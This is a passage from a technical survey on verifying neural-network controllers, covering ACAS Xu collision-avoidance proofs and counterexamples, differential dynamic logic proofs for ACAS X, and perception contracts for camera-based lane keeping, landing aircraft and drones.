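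Katz and colleagues checked for missing images by using a verification tool to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator could produce for the same state. Their measure, recall, is the share of training images whose closest match lies within a chosen distance. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black. Recall was not significantly worse for the restricted range than for the full one. It also exposed a faulty generator that seemed to produce only views between the centreline dashes. For the generator used in the proofs, the worst match differed slightly from the training image in the angle of the runway's edge line.

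The 10,000 training images all came from a flight simulator and showed one 200 m stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues measured recall on these same images, so their recall figure does not show how well the generator represents new images, let alone those from a real wing camera. Even a training image falls outside the proof unless the generator can produce it exactly. The margin argument from earlier could cover small differences, and the researchers plan to include noise around the generated images in future work. They also leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work, and these could change an image far more than a small margin allows.

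## From a proved network property to a safe system

Even with perfect sensors, a property proved for a single evaluation of the network does not show where a sequence of outputs will take the system. Much of the evidence for this comes from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and one of the most popular test cases for network verifiers. It advises its own aircraft, the *ownship*, when to turn away from another aircraft, the *intruder*.

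### A property proved for 42 networks

ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories: a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn left or right, and "clear of conflict", which requires no turn.

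Developers first stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight hardware. Researchers then compressed the table into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores every advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

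Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a new exact solver. One of them concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The input region is:

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 ft;
- direction within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead;
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite;
- own speed of at least 980 ft/s and intruder speed of at least 960 ft/s.

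The condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks, all except the three for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 s until loss of vertical separation. The solver proved it for all 42.

An intruder in this region is too close for the advisory to make much difference. Aviation engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Here the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they come within 500 ft horizontally in less than 0.7 s. In that time, a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by 2° and moves it sideways by less than 20 ft. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision occurs regardless of what the network advises. If they won't lose vertical separation for at least 5 s, they pass each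 other before then. Proving the property therefore rules out hardly any collisions, though the property is a reasonable check that the networks react to an intruder straight ahead.

The solver found counterexamples to two other properties, and people drew opposite conclusions from them. The first property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The second required a network that had advised a weak left turn to continue it or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large. That counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

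### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions in the closed loop. They count a collision when the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have no time left before losing vertical separation. Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

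1. Divide all possible collision states into small pieces, according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether their vertical separation is changing. The first attempt used 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this set of predecessor states is exact.
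3. Keep only the predecessors in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the piece. To find these, round the states to a grid and run the network once for each grid cell.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.
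5. Replay the path on the original networks without rounding. If they avoid the collision, make the grid finer and search again.

Because of the rounding, Bak and Tran only need to run a network a finite number of times and don't have to analyze its layers, so the method works for a network of any size or type. However, a proof applies only to the rounded system, and the original networks may behave differently between grid points. An engineer could make the proof apply to the aircraft by including the rounding step in its software, but this usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

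The plant model is deliberately favourable. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and at exactly the advised turn rate, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A collision under these assumptions is much more informative than a proof of safety would be, because sensor noise, a slow pilot or an unpredictable intruder cannot have caused it. A proof would still leave much unknown about the safety of real aircraft, which do worse on every count.

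The model also checks for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, the aircraft cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in about 0.4 s, so a collision can fall between two checks. The search also covers starting positions slightly earlier in the same encounter, which would often move the collision onto a check, but the networks might give different advisories from those positions. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

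### The collisions

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Own speed | Intruder speed | How the collision happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back |
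| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the ownship kept turning right until they lost vertical separation |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

None of these collisions contradicts the property proved for 42 networks, which applies only when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 980 ft/s or faster. In the second case, the aircraft would have missed each other if the system had issued no advisory.

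The fourth case probably results from how the system represents direction. An intruder directly behind the ownship can have a direction of either π or −π radians. These describe the same position, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory switched when the value jumped from one to the other. A local robustness proof around one of these values would not cover the other, because they are numerically too far apart for the ε-ball to include both.

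Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. They proved the rounded system safe for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s by checking 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. Even the lower limit, about 1,100 km/h, is faster than an airliner normally cruises. The rounded system was unsafe for speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and a finer grid led to the collision at 964.1 ft/s in the original system. That case barely counts as a collision, because the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when they lost vertical separation. In the first two cases the separation fell to 309 and 254 ft.

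Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same favourable assumptions, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe paths on average. When altitude changed, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. In 150 million runs with changing altitude, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 ft/s, below the 964.1 ft/s that the backward search found.

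These rates are not estimates of risk in real traffic, where speeds and directions are not evenly spread. Earlier developers had simulated 1.5 million encounters based on realistic manoeuvres and counted near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the second case.

The networks compress the table of an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence that the fielded system is unsafe. The replays also ran the networks rather than the table, so they do not show whether the table has the same faults. The result does show that a set of properties can hold for the components without making the system safe, even when the sensors and the aircraft behave perfectly.

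### Following the loop forwards

Most closed-loop tools work forwards, including the one researchers used for the F1/10 car. They start with a set of initial states, bound the network's outputs, use the plant model to bound the next states, and repeat. Loose bounds matter more here than in a single evaluation because the excess carries over from each step to the next. If every step made the set 5% too wide, after 60 steps it would be almost 19 times as wide as it should be. An apparent collision may then result only from the loose bounds, whereas Bak and Tran can replay the collisions they find.

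Bak and Tran compare their method with an earlier forward analysis of a simpler system called Horizontal CAS. With the aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s, the forward analysis took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same speeds in about 61 seconds, even though its networks are larger. However, the forward method can account for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's model leaves out. An engineer who expects those errors in service may learn more from the slower method, despite its looser bounds.

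Forward analysis usually covers a fixed period, such as the 7-second runs of the F1/10 car. That is enough for one turn in a hallway, but a cruise-control system has to be safe for a journey of any length.

### Proofs without a time limit

*Differential dynamic logic* can prove safety for an unlimited time. It describes a system as a program that mixes decisions with differential equations, and its typical statement has the form

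P → [α] Q

which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every possible run of the program α. For a controller, α is a loop: choose an action, let the machine move according to its equations, and choose again. The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, survives every pass through the loop and rules out a collision. Since each pass preserves the invariant, the number of passes does not matter.

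*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) applied this logic to ACAS X, the related system for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. It also chooses advisories from a large table. For each advisory, the researchers worked out a *safe region*, the positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near mid-air collision. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table. Parts of the table were provably safe, but in other situations following it could lead to a near mid-air collision. The researchers reported those situations to the development team.

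The proof assumes that:

- the system knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly;
- the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed;
- the ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed;
- the pilot starts to comply within 5 s, with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4, or within 3 s and with at least g/3 when the advisory strengthens an earlier one.

A simple encounter shows how much the assumptions about the pilot matter. Two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and the ownship's pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more. Suppose first that the pilot responds immediately with the minimum acceleration, a = g/4, or about 8 ft/s². The aircraft reaches the advised climb rate V after V/a = 3.1 s. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is

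Vt − V²/(2a) ≈ 25t − 39 ft

which exceeds 100 ft after 5.6 s. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are still more than 500 ft apart horizontally at that point.

A pilot who flies level for 5 s before responding needs 10.6 s to get 100 ft above the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues' model also allows the pilot to climb or descend with an acceleration of up to g/3 during the delay. In the worst case, the ownship is descending at 54 ft/s when the pilot starts to comply, and it is 274 ft lower by the time it reaches the advised climb rate. Getting 100 ft above the intruder then takes about 30 s, including the delay. At a closing speed of 1,000 ft/s, the advisory has to come when the aircraft are about 30,000 ft apart, compared with 6,000 ft for an immediate response. Both calculations use the same network or table and the same advisory.

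Pilots may also not follow an advisory at all. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting advice. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, acknowledge that their assumptions about the aircraft's paths make the proof possible but weaken the guarantee.

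Some assumptions make the analysis too strict. The 2015 model rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, although ACAS X might strengthen or reverse it in time. The 2016 paper therefore adds safe regions for advisories that a later advisory can correct.

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is harder to justify, since its pilot may also try to avoid a collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, drop this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who make independent decisions. They prove that, under stated conditions, the ownship always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits, which include a maximum vertical acceleration. Some such limit is necessary because an intruder that can match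 every climb and descent can prevent the ownship from gaining vertical separation. The proof does not apply if a real intruder exceeds the limit. It also shows only that a suitable manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to choose it.

More recent work makes such proofs easier to revise. Jeannin and colleagues describe each safe region with two equivalent formulas, one convenient for the proof and the other quick for a computer to check against the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reports that proving the ACAS X safety theorem with the quick formula used to take more than 200 proof commands. Its method reuses the existing proof and needs 16. This could make it more practical to repeat a proof after the model changes, but someone still has to find out that the model needs changing.

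### Deriving the network's property from the plant model

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends these proofs to neural networks. It starts with a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe for an unlimited time. It then derives a property of the network alone, which is that the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. If a sound verifier proves this property, the safety proof also applies to the system with the network in control.

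The braking car shows how this differs from choosing a threshold by hand. As before, a command u slows the car by 8u m/s², and the network now updates its command continuously. The car can stop within a distance d only if v² ≤ 16d, which serves as the invariant. The envelope permits any command that satisfies

u ≥ v²/(16d)

As long as the car obeys this rule, v²/d never increases, so the invariant continues to hold and the car stops before hitting the obstacle. The braking network from the first section satisfies the original property, u ≥ 0.5, but violates this rule. At 20 m and 15 m/s it commands 0.60, while the rule requires about 0.70.

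A wrong plant model can make the derived property too weak. Suppose a network always commands exactly v²/(16d), but full braking on a wet road slows the car at only 5 m/s². The proof still succeeds because it uses the model's value of 8 m/s². Starting 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the car brakes too gently at first and hits it at about 2.3 m/s. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car within 10 m, even on the wet road.

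Envelopes usually contain squares and products, as this one does, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the envelope's curved boundaries with straight pieces, run an ordinary exact verifier, and check each apparent counterexample against the original formula.

They tested this on networks that give vertical advisories, using the envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe for ACAS X. The intruder flew level, within 8,000 ft of the ownship's altitude, and the aircraft were 6 to 40 s from a near mid-air collision. The ownship's vertical speed was at most 100 ft/s. The networks' advisories were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". For the other six previous advisories, which all tell the pilot to climb or descend at a minimum rate, the networks were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428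 regions of counterexamples each. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the network reverses this to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and a near mid-air collision follows 6 s later.

The two safe results have a significant gap because the analysis ignores the "clear of conflict" advisory. It shows only that the networks' other advisories do not lead to a collision, so a network that always output "clear of conflict" would pass the same check without preventing any collisions.

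One of the two cases, the one after "do not climb", required exact solving. The straight-line approximation produced apparent counterexamples, and only the check against the original formula showed that none was real, so an incomplete method would have left the case undecided. The result still depends on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues allowed it to climb or descend, a partial search found real counterexamples after both "do not climb" and "do not descend".

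## Perception contracts

The collision-avoidance proofs in the previous section assume that the system has both aircraft's exact positions. A car that steers by camera estimates its position from images, and its estimates are always slightly wrong. Nobody can write down what correct perception means for a real camera, so it can't be proved that the perception network is correct. A perception contract instead sets a limit on the estimation error. The limit varies with the state, and the system is provably safe as long as the error never exceeds it.

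### Why "the network sees correctly" has no formal statement

For lane keeping, the output condition is easy to write. It might require the estimated distance from the lane centre to be within 10 cm of the true distance. The input region is harder to define because it would have to contain every image the camera could record at each true position. Explicit sensor equations can define this set only for very simple scenes, such as the computer-generated road described earlier. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues consider the set impossible to characterise formally for real cameras (*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, 2023). *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) cites the difficulty of defining safety over images as one reason vision-based controllers remain hard to verify.

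The 10 cm figure is also arbitrary. How much error is too much depends on the controller and the car, not on the camera or the network. The roboticist Luca Carlone says in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, "You don't need perfect perception." Perception only has to be good enough to keep the system safe.

### How much error a lane-keeping car can tolerate

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. A car has to stay within 0.5 m of the lane centre. Let y be its true offset, positive to the left, and let e be the perception error, so that the controller receives y + e. At each step the controller moves the car towards the centre by a fraction k of the offset it receives, while wind and bumps shift the car by d. The next offset is

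y′ = y − k(y + e) + d = (1 − k)y − ke + d

Take k = 0.4, and suppose that d never exceeds 0.08 m in either direction. In the worst case, the error and the disturbance both push the car outwards, so the car stays within the limit if

0.6|y| + 0.4|e| + 0.08 ≤ 0.5

Solving for the error gives the contract:

|e| ≤ 1.05 − 1.5|y|

The permitted error is 1.05 m at the centre of the lane, about 0.68 m halfway to the limit, and 0.30 m at the limit. If every error satisfies the contract, a car that starts within 0.5 m of the centre remains within 0.5 m after each step, however long the drive.

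A limit that did not depend on the state would have to be 0.30 m everywhere. It would rule out a perception module that errs by up to 0.6 m when the car is within 0.3 m of the centre and by up to 0.2 m elsewhere, even though that module keeps the car safe.

The contract is still stricter than necessary because it treats errors in both directions alike. When the car is at the left-hand limit, the largest allowable error to the right is 0.30 m. An estimate could place the car up to 1.80 m too far left without causing a departure, since the controller would then steer harder towards the centre.

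Real perception can be least accurate where the tolerance for error is smallest. Astorga and colleagues found that LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings, often failed when the car was at the edge of the road with its camera facing away from the centre. Some of those failures caused the controller to steer the car off the road.

### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a general definition. A contract M assigns to each state s a set M(s) of estimates that the perception module may return. Let o(s, c) be the estimate that the real module returns in state s under conditions c, such as the light level and the amount of fog. For a stated set S of states and a stated set C of conditions, M has to satisfy two requirements:

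- *Conformance:* for all s in S and all c in C, o(s, c) is in M(s).
- *Correctness:* the closed loop stays safe if, at every step, the controller receives any estimate in M(s).

In the lane example, M(y) is the interval of values within 1.05 − 1.5|y| of y, and the calculation above proves correctness.

Conformance and correctness imply that the real system is safe, provided that S contains every state it can reach. The system starts in a state that the proof covers. Conformance puts the next estimate inside M(s), and the proof covers every estimate in M(s), so it also covers the next state. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on S may look circular, because finding the reachable states seems to require a model of perception. In practice, S can be a crude overestimate, and a much tighter result then follows from the contract.

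As with any environment model, a more permissive contract makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder to prove.

Checking correctness involves no images, so engineers can use standard verification tools. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early version of the idea, checks the controller's code with CBMC, a program-analysis tool. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the perception error as an adversary and determines whether the worst sequence of errors and disturbances can make the system unsafe within a fixed time.

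Conformance does involve images. Astorga and colleagues state that it "cannot be formally proven", for the same reason that correct perception cannot be formally stated, and they rely on testing. Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect fully formal verification of perception models to remain difficult for the foreseeable future (*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*).

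### Learning a contract from images

The lane contract above depends only on the controller and the car, so it would be the same for any perception module. For a realistic car with nonlinear steering, Astorga and colleagues warn that the most general contract may be too complicated to write in a usable logic. They also doubt that people could write a simpler one by hand, because it has to fit the errors that a particular network makes. They therefore learn contracts from data:

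1. Collect images with known true positions and run the perception module on them. Label each pair of true and estimated values according to whether acting on the estimate preserves the safety invariant.
2. Fit a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs and rejects the others.
3. Use an optimisation solver to search for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the data as a pair to reject, and fit the tree again. If it finds none, the tree is the contract.

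They tested the method on a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet to follow a 4 m lane. The data consisted of 24,144 pairs from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and learned a separate contract for each.

The original invariant required that no step take the car further from the ideal position and heading. With perfect perception, the controller satisfies this. With a camera, a tiny error near the centre line can put the estimated position on the wrong side of the line, and the car then moves slightly away from the centre. Eighteen of the 40 regions contained images that broke the invariant, which was stricter than safety required. When the researchers relaxed it to allow small movements near the centre, the number fell to ten without any improvement in perception.

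With the relaxed invariant and speeds of 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, the method found a contract for all 40 regions when it used the true and estimated values as separate variables. In the ten regions with some harmful images, the contracts accepted only the harmless pairs. In a comparison at constant speed, an earlier method by Hsieh and colleagues, which describes the permitted errors with simple shapes, took about 5 seconds per region, while the newer method took more than 90. In the regions with harmful images, the earlier method covered only about half of the harmless pairs on average.

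Astorga and colleagues then recorded 800 new simulated drives and checked whether the contracts accepted the harmless estimates and rejected the harmful ones. In regions where all the original images were harmless, the contracts classified about 99.9% of the pairs correctly. In regions where some were harmful, they classified about 80% to 89% correctly, depending on the variables used.

This method is also subject to solver error, because the optimisation solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns a false counterexample. The researchers check the counterexamples with another solver, Z3. If every counterexample is false, they accept the contract, although they acknowledge that they have not strictly proved it correct.

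A learned contract can reveal errors that ordinary monitoring would miss. In one test, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detected only two lanes. The resulting estimate violated the contract, but a monitor that checked only the car's behaviour could have missed the error, because the car was moving slowly and acting on the estimate would have violated the invariant only at a higher speed. Checking the contract requires the car's true position, so engineers can do it only in a simulator or at a test site with extra sensors.

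### Finding the conditions in which a system is safe

No contract can satisfy both requirements if perception fails badly in some of the conditions in C. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, removes such conditions until a proof succeeds:

1. Choose a range of starting states, a range of conditions, and one nominal condition in which the system can work safely.
2. Sample states and conditions, run the real perception code on the resulting images, and fit a contract. For each state, the contract is a ball of permitted estimates. Regression sets its centre, which accounts for any consistent bias, and quantile regression makes it large enough to contain the required share of the samples.
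3. Calculate all the states the system could reach if perception returned any estimate that the contract permits.
4. If all these states meet the safety requirement, return the contract and the remaining conditions.
5. If at some moment all of them violate it, return the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
6. Otherwise, split the starting states, remove conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and go back to step 2.

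The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. If a share p̂ of n independent samples falls inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a gap of at most 1 percentage point with 99.9% confidence, n has to be about 34,500.

Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to two flight systems. The first is a simulated aircraft that starts its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes along its path or abandon the landing. The second is a drone that flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic model of the researchers'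 laboratory. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions and gives more weight to those that fit the latest image.

| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the fitted samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
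| Safe flights in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe flights in the removed conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

For the aircraft, the nominal ambient light level was 1.0 and the full range ran from 0.2 to 1.2. Unsurprisingly, the algorithm removed many conditions with a level below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a group of conditions with near-nominal ambient light and a sun angle of about 14° to 23°, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points. At the same sun angles, perception worked well in dim ambient light (0.4 to 0.6) because the sun made up for the lack of light. An engineer who tested light level and sun angle separately could easily have missed this interaction.

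With a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings from the states and conditions it identified, and all 30 violated the requirement.

For the drone, the accepted conditions formed a roughly round region near clear air and full light. In both studies, the high failure rates in the removed conditions suggest that the algorithm did not discard many harmless ones.

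### What conformance below 100% is worth

The safety theorem assumes that every estimate falls inside the contract, but neither study achieves this. The researchers aimed for a true conformance of 90% for the aircraft and only 70% for the drone, whose perception they describe as highly sensitive. The theorem therefore does not establish that the real systems are safe.

The simulated landings produced about 30,000 estimates, or 1,000 per landing. Of these, 410 fell outside the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing. Even so, only one aircraft left the set of states calculated in the proof, and none violated the safety requirement. The feedback loop evidently corrects many brief errors, but the proof does not account for this.

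The remaining evidence comes directly from the flights. Thirty safe landings out of 30 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 10%. For the drone's 20 safe flights, the limit is about 14%. These limits come from ordinary testing and would be the same without the contract.

In the risk inequality from earlier, perception contributes to P(not A) through the probability that at least one estimate in a run violates the contract. Suppose an engineer wants this probability to be at most 0.1% for a landing with 1,000 estimates. A one-in-a-million chance of violation per estimate is enough. To demonstrate that rate with 99.9% confidence, the engineer needs about 6.9 million independent samples without a single violation. Li and colleagues used 40,000 samples. Generating millions of simulated images is feasible, but the result then depends on the simulator's realism.

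The confidence calculation has another weakness. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, and a contract can match those samples better than new data. Measuring conformance on fresh samples would solve this problem. The simulated flights partly do this, although they follow a different distribution.

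Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. In both studies, conformance was higher during flights than on the fitted samples, probably because a working controller keeps the system close to its intended path. A system that has already strayed may spend its time in states where conformance is lower.

### Stability and conformal bounds

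*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires the aircraft to converge on its intended path, not just to stay inside a safe region. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If the function decreases for every estimate that the contract permits, the aircraft gets steadily closer to the path. The target is an error below 3.6 m.

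To check the decrease, they divide the states into a fine grid and apply CROWN, an incomplete bound-propagation method. If the check fails, the algorithm removes more conditions and tries again. It found contracts for simulated images and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, in which the researchers varied the light and snow. An exact solver might let the algorithm keep a few more conditions, but conformance would still depend on samples.

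*Conformal prediction* is another way to bound perception error. To get a 95% bound from 99 measured errors, an engineer takes the 95th smallest. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it stays within that bound with probability at least 95%. The method works for any network and any error distribution.

A single bound for all states can be too large where the tolerance is small. Suppose the bound in the lane example is 0.60 m when the car is within 0.3 m of the centre and 0.25 m when it is further out. A single bound has to cover both cases, so it would be close to 0.60 m, twice the permitted error at the lane limit, and the proof would fail. Separate bounds let the proof succeed, because the contract permits at least 0.60 m in the inner region and at least 0.30 m in the outer one.

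*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bounds vary with the state in this way, whereas previous approaches varied them with time. An optimisation algorithm chooses bounds that suit the safety proof. On the Mountain Car benchmark, its guarantees were tighter than those of the best existing method. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to divide the states into regions. If the system could be in any of several regions, the verifier has to follow each possibility. The method merges some of these possibilities, which makes the analysis faster but less precise. In two case studies, its results were less conservative than those of earlier methods.

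Each added region needs its own data, and longer runs increase the amount needed. To be 95% sure that no error exceeds its bound during a 50-step run, an engineer can require 99.9% confidence at each step, since a 0.1% chance of failure at each of 50 steps gives at most a 5% chance overall. A 99.9% conformal bound requires at least 999 measured errors in each region. With exactly 999, the bound is the largest of them, so one unusually bad image can make it too large for the proof.

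### From an estimate back to the true state

A contract gives the permitted estimates for each true state. While the car is driving, the controller has the estimate but not the true state, so it needs an *inverse perception contract*, which gives the set of true states that could have produced an estimate.

In the lane example, suppose the estimate is 0.20 m left. Under the contract, the true offset could be between 0.34 m right and 0.50 m left. A permissive contract is easy for the perception module to meet, but it gives the controller little information. A contract that limited the error to 0.10 m everywhere would narrow the range to between 0.10 and 0.30 m left.

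Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested the idea on a real quadcopter that used a camera to locate a landing pad. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-tracking system were not synchronised. The researchers trained a small network on 5,000 measurements to output an ellipsoid containing the pad's true position. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad or were larger than necessary.

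If the ellipsoid fits inside a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise, it flies closer and measures again. The quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials. A version that always relied on the camera's estimate failed in nine of ten.

They also tested longer camera delays than the one used in training. With the training delay, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. They then increased only the camera's buffer size, a software setting that makes the images lag further behind, and the figure rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and finally 11.05% with the same camera, quadcopter and network.

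A theorem bounds the ellipsoid's error rate on new data from the same distribution, but the bound is probably too loose to be useful here. One term grows with √(p/N), where p is the number of network weights and N the number of training samples. With roughly 10,000 weights, √(p/N) is about 1.4, and the theorem multiplies it by 12 and by a sensitivity constant. The bound therefore exceeds 100% unless that constant is below about 0.06. The measurements on separate flights are much better evidence of the error rate.

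### Correcting perception while driving

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to change the information that the controller receives. For each estimate, a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, produces a range of possible true states. The system selects the riskiest of these, such as the one closest to the car ahead, and the controller treats it as the true state.

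They tested this in a driving simulator with three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather, five of which were deliberately severe combinations of fog and rain. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With its actual perception module, based on LaneNet and the object detector YOLOv8, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 (73%), and the car remained safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios. Journeys took 2.8% longer on average, so the car was not staying safe simply by stopping.

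On separate test data, the range contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. Miao and colleagues report that the true state fell outside the range at some point in all 12 scenarios that the correction did not fix. They expect any method that learns from data to have the same problem.

The results also depended on the steering method. Of the 15 unsafe scenarios for each controller, the correction fixed all of them with simple geometric steering, 12 with a Stanley controller, and 6 with Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the path. This may be because the controllers took the car into different states, including some where perception was poorer.

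Another possible reason is that the safety theorem assumes not only conformance but also that any action safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking, because braking hard enough for an obstacle 10 m away is also hard enough for one 20 m away. It can fail for steering. In the lane example with an estimate of 0.20 m, the riskiest state is 0.50 m to the left, so the controller would move the car 0.20 m to the right. If the car is really 0.34 m to the right of the centre, this takes it to 0.54 m, outside the limit even without a disturbance. Acting on the uncorrected estimate would have kept the car within the limit in both cases.

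### Whether a contract only renames the problem

A sceptic can object that conformance still depends on the relationship between images and the world, which nobody could formalise. The set of conditions C is also a model, and it contains only what someone thought to vary. The contract for the landing aircraft covers ambient light and the angle of the sun, but it gives no assurance about standing water that reflects the sun, however many samples the researchers draw. A contract learned in one environment also may not hold in another, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats as a separate problem from proving safety.

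The objection is correct about what remains unproved, but a contract still helps testers by specifying what to measure, in which states, and which values are acceptable. Without one, they can report that a perception module has an average error of 0.2 m, but that doesn't show whether the car will stay in its lane. In the lane example, the error must be below 0.30 m at the lane limit, and testers can use a test track with accurate position sensors to measure how often the module meets that requirement. If engineers replace the perception network but keep the controller and the contract, they have to repeat only the conformance tests.

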